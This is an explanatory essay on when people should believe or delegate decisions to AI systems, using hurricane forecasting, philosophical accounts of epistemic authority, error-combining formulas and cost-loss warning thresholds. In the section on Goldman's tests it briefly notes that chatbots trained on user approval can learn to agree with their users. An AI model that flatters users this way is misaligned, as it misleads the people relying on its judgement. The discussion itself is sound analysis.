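# Deferring to AI judgement on climate, war and cyber risk

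## What does it mean to depend on a machine's judgement?

Deferring to an AI system means adopting its judgement because it came from the system, even when one's own reasoning points elsewhere. This is a new form of epistemic dependence, the common practice of relying on another person or a machine for beliefs one cannot check oneself. Patients rely on doctors in this way, and airline passengers rely on engineers they never meet. In the 2020s, people began to rely on AI systems to forecast hurricanes, help armed forces choose targets and find faults in software. The systems do better than human experts at some of these tasks. Philosophers ask when it is reasonable to believe such a source, psychologists study how well people's trust matches its reliability, and political theorists ask who has the right to act on its output.

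Hurricane Isaias, which struck the Gulf Coast of the United States in October 2026, is a useful example. Early on 8 October, the day before landfall, forecasters' computer models disagreed about its track. Physics-based models, which solve the equations of the atmosphere, put it further west than AI models, which apply patterns learned from decades of past weather. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026) records that the official track relied on two aids, a consensus method and the average of a set of forecasts from Google DeepMind's AI model, because these had performed best that year. The governor of Alabama ordered visitors out of Baldwin County and Dauphin Island that day, and by the next morning the governor of Florida had ordered evacuations in seven Panhandle counties, according to ABC News' *Hurricane Isaias prompts evacuation orders for Florida,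 Alabama counties* (2026). The storm came ashore at Destin, inside the evacuation area. The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry reported in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026) that the main physics-based systems had put landfall too far west and at least a day too late.

Deferring to an AI can mean believing its forecast, following its recommendation or letting it act. In Florida, only the first clearly happened with the AI model. The forecasters came to believe that the storm would probably go east. The model produced only positions and wind speeds, with no recommendation. Advice such as "Evacuate Okaloosa County" requires a view about how much disruption is worth how much safety, and that view came from elected officials. Nobody delegated the evacuation order to software. Delegation means letting a system act on its judgement without a person approving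 each act.

Suppose a state let a program send an evacuation order to every phone in a county whenever the chance of a deadly storm surge passed 20 per cent. Some orders would be false alarms, and some surges would arrive without an order. Raising the threshold to 40 per cent would mean fewer false alarms but more missed surges. No forecast, however good, determines where the threshold should be, so two governors can believe the same forecast and rationally give different orders.

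The usual terms for human control describe this last stage. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each order before it goes out. A human on the loop watches and can intervene, say by cancelling an order within ten minutes. With the human out of the loop, the program sends its orders and nobody is in a position to stop them. People also use "in the loop" more loosely. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett calls for "trusted experts in the loop", meaning people who compare the models and explain the risk. A governor who signs every order is in the loop in the strict sense but may still have no means of checking the track. Automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output because one trusts the machine, can then make the signature a formality.

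### Hardwig on believing what one cannot check

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that a belief can be rational even if the believer cannot check it. Suppose an expert has evidence for a proposition and a layperson has none, but the layperson has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. Hardwig thinks this is enough to make the layperson's belief rational, even if the layperson has not done the research, could never learn to do it, and could neither judge nor understand the expert's evidence. He uses himself as an example, since he believes relativity physics but could not master freshman calculus.

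B's reasons are odd because they are about A, not the proposition. Learning that A has evidence for the proposition does not strengthen the case for it, and a chain of people vouching for each other must end with someone who holds the evidence. One might object that an expert's word is evidence because experts are so often right. Hardwig replies that when two experts disagree, the first expert's evidence counts against the second's, and B's confidence in the first expert adds nothing to that evidence. His argument does not depend much on this reply, since B's reasons would still depend on A's even if an expert's word counted as evidence.

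His main argument concerns what follows from denying the conclusion. In any complex society, far more is known than one person can check. If unchecked belief were irrational, the more a society knew, the less rational its members would be. Someone who tried to check everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than one who trusted the right people. A second opinion doesn't restore independence, because it means trusting another person.

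Hardwig concludes from this that where expert opinion exists, laypeople ought not to make up their own minds. They may raise objections, but the expert has to judge whether those objections are any good. He allows that a layperson can rationally refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. When the best experts disagree, he thinks the layperson should suspend belief or admit that any choice between them has no rational basis. Later philosophers disagree about whether an authority's judgement should replace one's own reasons (the preemption view) or be weighed together with them (the total evidence view).

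Scientists are in the same position inside their own fields. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups then went through more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 that involved charmed particles. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper came about. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group as a whole knows it.

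### When the source is a machine

The forecasters who relied on the DeepMind model are experts, but they are in B's position in relation to it. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Jessica Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, that this makes scientists "a little uncomfortable" because they like to know why an answer is right. Asking the developers would not help much, because most of them are software engineers, not meteorologists, and the model is a neural network, a program that fits a very large set of numbers to past data. Each of the 99 physicists could at least have explained their own part of the work. Here, the people vouching for the model ultimately rely on those fitted numbers, and none of them can explain why it predicts a particular track.

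AI systems also lack much else that supports trust in a human expert. A doctor has training, colleagues who may notice mistakes, a licence to lose and a risk of being sued. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) draws this contrast with clinicians and classes AI systems as "cognitive artifacts", tools that help people with intellectual tasks but have no expertise, judgement or responsibility of their own. Any reputation or liability belongs to the company that built the system or the agency that uses it. Hardwig's grounds for refusing to defer likewise apply to these organisations rather than to the system. A hurricane model has no stake in where the storm goes, but its developer wants people to think well of the model. Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center* (2026), which credits the company's system with helping to give Jamaica more time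 to prepare for Hurricane Melissa in 2025, is therefore testimony from an interested party. Hogsett, whose agency worked with the company on the model, also praised the AI guidance for Melissa, but warned against judging any tool by one storm.

The philosopher Inkeri Koskinen (2023) argues in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* that the missing accountability matters a great deal. On the standard account, scientists who depend on work they cannot inspect need to trust each other, not merely rely on each other, and they can have this kind of trust only in agents whom others can hold to account. Dependence on an opaque AI system does not fit this account. *Of Opaque Oracles*, a reply to Koskinen, offers AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a counterexample, arguing that scientists can rely on it without that kind of trust.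 Duede (2022) denies that the obvious substitute for such trust, a record of past success, can by itself justify reliance on a deep learning model, whether the record belongs to such models in general or to the particular one in use.

Duede's view looks too strict for hurricane tracks. The National Hurricane Center checks its own forecasts and the main models against what the storms did, and in 2025 it found the DeepMind average slightly more accurate than its official track forecasts at short range. Forecasters therefore know more about the model's record than most patients know about their surgeon's. But Meszaros reports that the same model did worse than the official forecast on the strength of Isaias, so a good record on tracks is no reason to trust it on wind speeds.

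People also want more than accuracy from a source. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) takes from the philosophy of testimony the idea that a trustworthy source must be both competent and responsive to its audience's needs and vulnerabilities. A hurricane forecast's track error in kilometres measures only competence. People at the hurricane center provide the responsiveness by smoothing out jumps between model runs and turning the track into a warning that households can use. So having no one to hold accountable does little to weaken belief in a well-tested forecast, but it matters more for advice and action, where somebody may have to answer for the result.

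### Calibrated forecasts and the Brier score

Most forecasts are given as probabilities, which makes a track record harder to judge. If a forecaster gives an 80 per cent chance of a hurricane and none comes, the forecast may still have been good, so the test has to cover many forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, events given an 80 per cent chance should happen about 80 per cent of the time.

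The Brier score measures how close probability forecasts are to what happened. Each forecast scores (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The scores are averaged over all forecasts, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

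The score squares the error to reward honest forecasts. If the true chance of the event is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when f equals p. With a true chance of 0.8, a forecast of 0.8 has an expected score of 0.16, while a forecast of 0.99 has a worse expected score of about 0.196.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. If 60 of 200 threatened coastlines are hit, a forecaster who gave each one a 0.3 chance is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in deciding which to evacuate. That forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21. Another forecaster says 0.9 for 50 of the coastlines, and 45 of them are hit, and says 0.1 for the other 150, and 15 of them are hit. This forecaster is also calibrated, and scores 0.09.

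The Brier score also treats false alarms and missed storms alike. A forecast of 0.8 before a storm that never comes gets a penalty of 0.64, and so does a forecast of 0.2 before one that does. Yet the false alarm might mean a needless night in a motel, while the missed storm might kill someone. A good Brier score is therefore a reason to believe a forecaster's probabilities, but it does not determine how likely a storm must be to justify an evacuation.

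### Bostrom's principle

The strongest general claim for deferring to machines comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A superintelligence here is a mind that far exceeds human ability in practically every field. As the EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* paraphrases the claim, such a mind's beliefs are more likely to be true than human beliefs, so humanity should defer to it whenever feasible.

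If a machine is more reliable than a person, the case for deferring to it is strong. Say the machine is right on 95 per cent of some set of yes-or-no questions and the person on 70 per cent. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right. However their errors overlap, the disagreements the machine gets right must outnumber those the person gets right by 25 per 100 questions. A person who always sided with themselves would therefore get 25 fewer answers right per 100 than if they had always deferred. To do better than constant deference, they would have to identify in advance the disagreements in which the machine is wrong.

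But the principle concerns a superintelligence, and a hurricane model that beats others at forecasting tracks but does worse on intensity is not one. For a system like that, the premise has to be shown for each field, and sometimes for each task. The principle is also a rule of thumb about belief, and does not extend to letting a superintelligence act freely. It concerns what the machine believes, but people would have only what the machine tells them, so Hardwig's exception for the expert who lies would still apply.

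### Climate, war and cyber risk

How far a track record can justify deferring to an AI system depends on the field. A hurricane gives days of warning, and landfall soon shows which forecast was right, but nobody relying on a climate projection for 2080 can wait for the result. In neither case is an opponent trying to defeat the forecast. In war, an enemy can hide from a targeting system or feed it decoys once he learns what it looks for. A decision may have to come within minutes, and the outcome can stay in doubt for years. After a strike, it may never become clear whether the dead were combatants. Attacks on computer networks can unfold in seconds, faster than a person can read an alert. A program that crashes on command confirms a software flaw at once, while an intrusion that the defence missed may leave no sign for months. The attacker can also buy the same defensive product and practise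 against it, so a record built on last year's attacks may be a poor guide to the next one.

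## When is it reasonable to believe an AI over yourself or a human expert?

Suppose a forecaster studies the satellite images and expects a hurricane to come ashore 100 km west of where an AI model predicts. The model has a better record than she does. On the preemption view, she should drop her own estimate and adopt the model's. On the total evidence view, she should treat the model's forecast as very strong evidence and weigh it together with her own.

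### The track-record argument

The preemption view began as a theory of law and politics. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority's decision replaces some of the reasons people would otherwise act on. When two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, the ruling already reflects their reasons. Weighing those reasons again alongside the ruling would count them twice and make the arbitration pointless.

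Linda Zagzebski's *Epistemic Authority* (2012) extends this idea to belief, and *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) treats her account as the classical theory in the field. On this account, when a person conscientiously judges someone else to be their superior in some subject, the superior's belief replaces the person's own reasons on the matter rather than being added to them. *Deferring to Expertise whilst Maintaining Autonomy* explains that judging conscientiously means using one's faculties as well as one can to get to the truth.

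Raz's argument for letting an authority's judgement replace your own relies on track records. Suppose an authority is right more often than you are on a class of questions, and you give its opinion extra weight but still side with yourself when your own reasons seem strong enough. You then make mistakes at its rate when you follow it and at your own, higher rate when you overrule it, so you would do better to follow it every time.

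Raz's argument is weakest in its claim about the cases where you overrule the authority, because you might be good at picking them. In the last section's example, the machine is right on 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions and the person on 70 per cent. If their errors are unrelated, they disagree on 320 of every 1,000 questions, and the machine is right on 285 of these and the person on 35. Feeling certain would justify the person in overruling the machine only if they were more than eight times as likely to feel certain in the 35 cases where they are right as in the 285 where they are wrong. Ordinary confidence is rarely that informative, but knowing that a broken sensor had fed the machine false data might be. So the argument supports a strong presumption in favour of the better source, but it does not show that overruling that source is always a mistake.

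### Lange's three objections

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, the philosopher Benjamin Lange (2025) applies this argument to machines. On the view he calls AI preemptionism, the output of a recognised "artificial epistemic authority" replaces the user's own reasons for or against a proposition. Lange sees the appeal of this view, since narrow AI systems don't get tired, lack some human biases and can improve much faster than a person can. He also says they are free of social and economic pressures, which is too generous because the companies that build them face those pressures.

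Lange nonetheless rejects AI preemptionism, because he thinks three familiar objections to preemption become stronger when the authority is a machine. One is uncritical deference. Any authority can overlook something a layperson knows, but if a system is opaque and nearly always right, its users may assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. A patient might assume, for example, that a diagnostic program knows about an allergy that nobody entered in the record. This is a real danger, but a preemptionist can agree that the patient has made a mistake, because the program has no authority over a fact it never received.

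Another objection, entrenchment, is that someone who defers completely to a bad authority, such as a cult leader, may no longer be able to discover that the authority is bad. Lange thinks AI makes this worse because algorithms also select much of what people see, and because AI systems lack the "failure markers" that help people notice when human experts are wrong, such as hesitation, self-doubt and reasoning that others can follow.

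His point about failure markers is out of date, since many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. But *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* argues that visible reasoning encourages users to see the system as superior and defer to it, so text that might have exposed a mistake can increase trust instead. The paper holds that a system's authority is legitimate only if people understand well enough what it does and what it cannot do. Forecasters who know that a hurricane model predicts tracks well and intensity less well have that understanding, even though they cannot follow its calculations.

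Lange's remaining objection is that people lose their own grounds for belief. A human expert's reasons can usually be reconstructed, at least in part, but many AI systems return only an answer. Lange imagines a doctor who accepts a system's diagnosis without knowing which features it weighed most heavily, then stops thinking about the case, so that the doctor's belief depends entirely on the output. A defender of preemption can reply that the doctor can remember their own reasons without using them to decide this question. Even so, doctors who never use their own reasoning may lose the skill.

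### Does the total evidence view give different advice?

Lange's alternative is a total evidence view, on which the AI's output contributes to the user's reasons without replacing them. He turns this into a rule. The user should withhold or reconsider deference if any of four conditions holds:

- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
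- A comparably reliable authority, human or AI, disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise, the user defers. Because a dissenting expert must be "comparably" reliable, a radiologist's disagreement with a scan-reading system suspends deference only if the radiologist is about as reliable as the system. If the radiologist's record is clearly worse and no other condition holds, the user defers to the system under Lange's rule.

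In practice, this is very close to preemption with exceptions. Suppose our forecaster knows nothing that the model lacks, and none of the four conditions holds. Preemption and Lange's rule then both require her to adopt the model's landfall point. Her own estimate, 100 km to the west, doesn't affect what she believes, though the total evidence view was supposed to give it some weight.

The exceptions don't separate the two views either. A preemptionist also needs to know that the system is reliable, that the question is within its field and that no equal authority disagrees. A preemptionist can also consider evidence the system missed. For Raz, an authority's judgement replaces only the reasons it was meant to take into account. For example, an arbitrator who never heard about a second contract has not settled what that contract requires.

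Lange claims that his view keeps human experts engaged and gives a reason for human oversight based on accuracy as well as morality. Both benefits come from having to watch for the four conditions, which a preemptionist with the same exceptions would also have to do. *Credible LLMs* (2025), a set of slides from the University of Stuttgart, argues that AI expertise requires a total evidence view because nothing else secures meaningful human control. That is a reason to keep people in charge of decisions, but it does not show that their beliefs will be more accurate if they hold on to their own reasons.

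A graded version of the view does differ from preemption. In *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare*, a later paper on chatbots, Lange makes the weight given to an output proportional to the system's demonstrated reliability. On such a view, the forecaster's prediction might end up slightly west of the model's. Whether it should depends on how her errors relate to the model's.

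### Combining two estimates

Suppose that the AI and the human each give a number and that both are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero over many cases. Let a be the typical size of the AI's errors and h the typical size of the human's (strictly, the standard deviations). Let r be the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall together exactly. If the human's estimate gets weight w and the AI's gets 1 − w, the average squared error of the blend is

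w²h² + (1 − w)²a² + 2w(1 − w)·r·a·h

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight on the human:

w = (a² − r·a·h) / (a² + h² − 2r·a·h)

If a = 1 and h = 2, the human's typical error is twice the AI's. When their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), w = 1/5, so the human's estimate should get 20 per cent of the weight. When r = 0.5, the numerator is 1 − 1 = 0, so the human's estimate should get no weight. The table applies this to landfall forecasts, with typical errors of 50 km for the AI and 100 km for the human.

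| Correlation of errors (r) | Best weight on the human | Typical error of the blend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 45 km |
| 0.25 | 12.5% | 48 km |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50 km |
| 0.8 | −33% | 45 km |

If the errors are unrelated, the forecaster should therefore settle 20 km west of the model's estimate. The weight in the last row is negative because, at such a high correlation, the human's errors tend to be exaggerated versions of the AI's. The best estimate then lies beyond the AI's, on the side away from the human's. Few people would know the correlation well enough to act on this.

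Preemption fits the case where the human's estimate deserves no weight. Suppose the model makes the best possible use of everything the forecaster knows, so that her estimate equals the model's plus unrelated errors of her own. The correlation between their errors is then exactly a/h, which is 0.5 here, and her best weight is zero. The model's estimate already reflects her reasons, just as the arbitrator's ruling reflected the two parties' reasons.

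When the correlation is lower than a/h, her own judgement adds useful information, which strict preemption discards. Lange's rule also discards it when none of his conditions applies. The graded total evidence view is more accurate than either, provided she can get the weights right.

That proviso is the best point in favour of preemption. A blend beats the AI alone only if the human's weight is above zero and below twice the best value, a limit of 40 per cent here when the errors are unrelated. A forecaster who split the difference with the model would have a typical error of 56 km, worse than if she had ignored her own estimate. People working with AI systems often do worse than the system would have done alone. As the AI's advantage grows, the choice between blending and deferring entirely matters less. If the human's errors were ten times the AI's and unrelated to them, the best weight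 on the human would be about 1 per cent, and the blend would cut the typical error by only half a per cent.

The formula also helps to explain Lange's conditions. If the user knows something the AI missed, the user's errors and the AI's are probably less correlated. If an equally reliable expert disagrees, then a = h, and the two judgements deserve equal weight at any correlation below 1. On a question outside the system's field, a is likely to be larger than the system's record suggests. The formula assumes no systematic bias, so someone has to correct for any bias before combining the judgements.

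To estimate the correlation, the forecaster needs a record of the forecasts she made before seeing the model's. If she looks at the model's forecast first, her own will probably move towards it, and she may mistake the agreement for confirmation. *From data to meaning*, a paper on nursing, recommends "epistemic heed", exercising human judgement as far as possible while attending carefully to what the AI produces. This is good advice for a nurse who can see that a patient has turned grey when the monitoring system has only the pulse and blood pressure, but it is less useful to a nurse who is reading the same numbers as the system.

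### Can an AI be an authority at all?

Both views assume that an AI can be an epistemic authority, and some philosophers deny this. On the standard account, an authority knows or understands much more about a field than a novice does. Knowledge requires belief, and a language model arguably has no beliefs. Rico Hauswald (2025) sees a dilemma, because people relate to these models in several of the ways a novice relates to an expert. In *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, Moti Mizrahi (2025) sets out three options: deny that the models are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the standard account. Hauswald chooses the third. In his view, deferring to a language model means treating its outputs as strong enough indicators of the truth to justify adopting the beliefs they suggest.

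Lange goes further and thinks any account that requires an authority to have beliefs must be wrong, because the intuition that some AI systems already serve as authorities is so compelling. This will not persuade anyone who lacks that intuition.

Mizrahi objects to Hauswald that language models are "bullshit machines", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of "bullshit" as speech that is indifferent to the truth, and that they cannot take responsibility for what they produce. Hauswald's reply, listed by the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, is titled *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?* This is a good question, because people are right to believe a thermometer even though it is also indifferent to the truth.

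The objection about responsibility is harder to answer. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) argues that a machine's "assertions" can justify belief or action only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. The National Hurricane Center accepts responsibility for official hurricane forecasts. But suppose an amateur ran an abandoned model at home and found that it had predicted the tracks of the last 50 storms very well. Even if nobody accepted responsibility for its next forecast, she would have good reason to believe it, because the forecast would be evidence despite not being testimony.

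In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue that high accuracy doesn't make an AI an expert whom people are obliged to rely on, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems don't have. But they argue that a person who has successfully made an AI system their own can form a "hybrid" agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. The system alone can have only "weak authority" in certain contexts, according to a summary by the University of Zurich's Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine.

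The hybrid of human and model is a fair description of a forecaster who knows how her model tends to behave. She can explain a forecast to the public and notice when the model is handling a case it isn't suited to. But the hybrid is not always more accurate than the model alone. If her errors correlate with the model's at the level where her own forecast deserves no weight, the hybrid can at best match the model.

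A related dispute is about comparing AI systems with human experts. Amber Ross (2022) observes that people routinely treat highly trained experts' judgements as well grounded, and suggests comparing opaque AI with these experts. Eloïse Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, objects to a family of arguments from this analogy. In particular, she denies that experts and AI systems deserve the same blind trust from laypeople just because both are "black boxes". In the abstract of a talk, *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, she also complains that people "unscrupulously" present artificial systems as able to make decisions or issue diagnoses.

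Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* that the analogy was meant to show only that an AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They regard AI as a new kind of case, in which "scientific instrument" and "expert" may not exclude each other. Duede had earlier argued that belief in an AI's reliability differs from both trust in an instrument and trust in an expert.

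Boisseau is right that opacity is no reason to trust a system, since a sealed box with a coin inside is opaque too. But this doesn't refute Majszak and Sartori's narrower claim, because it could be reasonable to trust a system for its reliability even if it isn't an expert in any fuller sense. How an outsider could find out that the system is reliable then matters more than whether to call it an authority.

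### Goldman's tests for choosing between experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between two experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. Goldman had human experts in mind, and some of these tests work better than others on AI.

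Arguments are of limited use in deciding whether to believe an AI. Goldman thought that a novice who couldn't follow two experts' arguments might still notice which of them answered objections better. But a chatbot can argue fluently for either side on request, so its skill in debate is poor evidence that it is right, and a hurricane model produces no arguments to judge. Goldman's test works much better when an argument leads to a result anyone can check, such as when a claim that a program has a flaw is backed by a way to make it crash.

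Agreement among sources adds evidence only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, so even a thousand of them agreeing with him adds no evidence beyond his own word. AI models trained on the same data can be a little like those followers. If ten models each had a typical error of 50 km and their errors were unrelated, averaging them would reduce the error to 16 km. If each pair's errors had a correlation of 0.8, averaging would reduce it only to 45 km. A chatbot's agreement with its own user is even weaker evidence, because developers train many chatbots partly on users' approval, which can teach them to agree.

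Passing an exam is also weaker evidence of competence for an AI system than for a person. A doctor who has passed medical exams can usually handle related problems that the exams left out, while an AI system may pass the same exams and fail at one of those problems. *Do we perceive Large Language Models as Epistemic Experts?* (2024) makes a similar point using Goldman's notion of expertise, which requires the ability to apply knowledge to new questions, and calls the claim that language models are experts "a complicated matter".

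An appraisal is worth more if it comes from people who tested the system on the relevant task. *Of Opaque Oracles* argues that what matters is whether trustworthy researchers have run empirical tests that establish a system's reliability in a given context. On this view, the trust that Koskinen found missing from the machine is placed in the people who tested it. Evidence of interest or bias also mostly concerns people, such as the developer who chose what to reward in training.

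Track records are the test that works best on AI. Goldman pointed out that a novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether a predicted eclipse arrives on time. Testers can also run one version of an AI model on thousands of past cases before anyone relies on it, while a surgeon usually needs years to build a record that long. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) accordingly asks for falsifiability as well as competence and "virtuous behavior" in a trustworthy AI. Testers have to check that the past cases were not in the training data, or the model may have memorised the outcomes. They also have to repeat the tests when a company replaces the model, because the record belongs to the old version.

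Applying any of these tests takes judgement, which may seem to conflict with requiring people to set their own reasons aside. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) describes this as a tension between using evidence to identify an authority and believing that authority because of its standing. The tension is manageable because the two judgements concern different things. For example, someone who could never forecast a hurricane may still be able to read a table of past forecasting errors.

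Most people will never see such a table, though. Jamie Watson (2025) argues in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* that the public is not equipped to judge disagreements between experts. Disagreements between an expert and a machine are unlikely to be easier. Suppose a resident of Destin finds an AI forecast on a phone app that contradicts the hurricane center's. She should normally believe the center, because its forecasters have probably seen the AI's forecast, know how that model has done in past storms, and may have evidence that it lacks. If the center adopts the AI's track over its own forecasters' first guess, she has good reason to believe the AI too, because people who checked its record decided to rely on it.

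## When does handing over a decision reduce expected harm?

A forecaster who accepts a model's prediction of where a storm will make landfall has changed only her beliefs, and she can revise them later. If the model closed roads and evacuated hospitals, its mistakes could do harm before anyone noticed them. Whether to delegate therefore depends on how much harm mistakes would do as well as how often they happen.

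### The case for delegation

Suppose a program gets 1 decision in 100 wrong and the people it would replace get 3 wrong. Over 10,000 decisions, keeping the people in charge causes about 200 extra mistakes. These mistakes also harm people, but they attract less blame because they come from carrying on as before. In some tasks, AI already does about as well as experts. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI working alone found about 98 breast cancers for every 100 that pairs of radiologists found, which met the trial's standard for being no worse.

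Speed can matter more than accuracy. US Air Force software takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground and pulls it up. A pilot who has blacked out can't approve the manoeuvre, and an alert one might approve it too late. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since 2014.

Software can also handle more cases than people can. Breast radiologists are in short supply, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, but software could read a whole country's scans overnight. It can give two patients with identical scans the same answer, and if testers find a fault, the developer can correct it everywhere at once.

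### A simple model

Delegation reduces expected harm when

e_A × K < e_H × K + D

where e_A is the AI's error rate, e_H is the human's error rate, K is the cost of an error and D is the cost of the delay that human review causes.

Suppose the AI errs 3 per cent of the time, the human errs 1 per cent of the time, and human review costs 5,000 in delay. If an error costs 200,000, delegation has an expected cost of 6,000 and human review 7,000 (2,000 from errors and 5,000 from delay), so delegation is better. If an error costs 1,000,000, delegation has an expected cost of 30,000 and human review only 15,000. The two are equal when the cost of an error is K = D / (e_A − e_H), where D is the cost of delay and e_A and e_H are the AI and human error rates. In this example, K is 250,000.

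If the AI is at least as accurate as the human, delegation reduces expected harm in this model, however harmful an error would be. The harm from an error matters when the AI is faster but less accurate.

The harm from delay is rarely fixed. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a workplace where time spent checking an AI's draft holds up other tasks. Review is worth the time only if the draft is risky enough, and the more harm it does to make other work wait, the riskier the draft must be to justify a check. For example, a radiologist who rereads a scan that is almost certainly clear may be delaying the reading of a scan that shows a problem.

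### The threshold for a warning

Many decisions come down to whether a danger is likely enough to act on. Let p be the probability of the event, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. A warning has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and silence has an expected cost of pM. Warning is better when pM is larger than (1 − p)F, which means when p is above

p* = F / (F + M)

The evacuation program in the first section sent its orders when the chance of a deadly surge reached 20 per cent. That threshold is right only if a missed surge is four times as bad as a false alarm. If it is one and a half times as bad, the threshold should be 40 per cent.

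Meteorologists get the same result from the cost-loss model. Protection costs C whether or not the event occurs, and the event costs L without protection, so protecting lowers the expected cost when p is above C/L. A false alarm wastes C, and a miss costs L − C more than protection would have. Putting these two costs into the formula for p* also gives C/L.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the cost-loss rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers each lose an hour's work worth $10 when they respond to a warning, and a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, the ratio of cost to loss (C/L) is 60/600, or 10 per cent. The boy should shout if he thinks the chance of a wolf is at least 10 per cent, even though up to nine in ten of his warnings could then be false alarms.

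A cost-loss ratio is the cost of protecting against an event divided by the loss that protection would prevent, and protection is worthwhile when the event's probability exceeds this ratio. *GenCast* (2023), which describes an AI weather model, gives 0.01 to 0.2 as typical ratios for severe weather. People with ratios this low need forecasts that give probabilities. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares a single AI forecast with an ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread gives a probability. For unusually high temperatures a day ahead, the single forecast had value only for users with ratios between 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble had value from 0.01 to 0.71. Someone who should act on a 2 per cent chance would have gained nothing from the single forecast.

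People may heed warnings less when more of them are false, and Roulston and Smith worked out the best probability threshold for issuing a warning in that case. When they assumed that the share of people who comply equals the threshold, the best threshold for a low-cost precaution was about 58 per cent. The UK Met Office was then using 60 per cent for its early warnings. But they chose that assumption for simplicity, and they admit that nobody knows much about how compliance varies. For rare events and a public very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold cut expected costs by less than 5 per cent.

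A governor can also wait for the next forecast. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (Jewson, Scher and Messori) extends the cost-loss model to this choice. Waiting makes sense if the forecast is likely to change a lot and acting later is only slightly worse than acting now. For an evacuation, acting later can be much worse, because the roads fill up and the wind arrives.

### Why a perfect probability does not settle the matter

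The two governors in the first section could believe the same forecast and still give different orders, because they could disagree about F and M. Choosing p* is therefore a value judgement, even when the probability is exactly right. Who has the right to choose p* is a separate question about legitimacy.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that no evidence proves a hypothesis for certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A manufacturer should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

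Critics such as Richard Jeffrey held that scientists could avoid these judgements by reporting probabilities and leaving others to act on them. Rudner had anticipated this objection and replied that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p. This isn't convincing, because a forecaster can give 30 per cent as her best estimate without deciding that the evidence for that exact figure is strong enough. Roulston and Smith side with the critics on forecasting, arguing that a yes-or-no forecast hides an assumption about users' costs, while a probability lets users apply their own.

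Heather Douglas makes a better argument for Rudner's conclusion in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She uses the philosopher Carl Hempel's term "inductive risk" for the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. She argues that scientists also take such risks earlier, when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results, so these choices are already part of the final result when anyone sees it. In a study of whether a chemical causes cancer, for example, a stricter test for statistical significance means fewer false positives but more false negatives.

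An AI's probabilities can also reflect its developers' choices. If the developers of a cancer detector count doubtful scans as cancer in the training data, its probabilities will be higher, and a hospital that sees only the probabilities can't undo that choice. This matters more in fields where labelling the data takes more judgement. It takes little judgement to record where a hurricane came ashore, but a lot to decide whether a man seen carrying something was a combatant.

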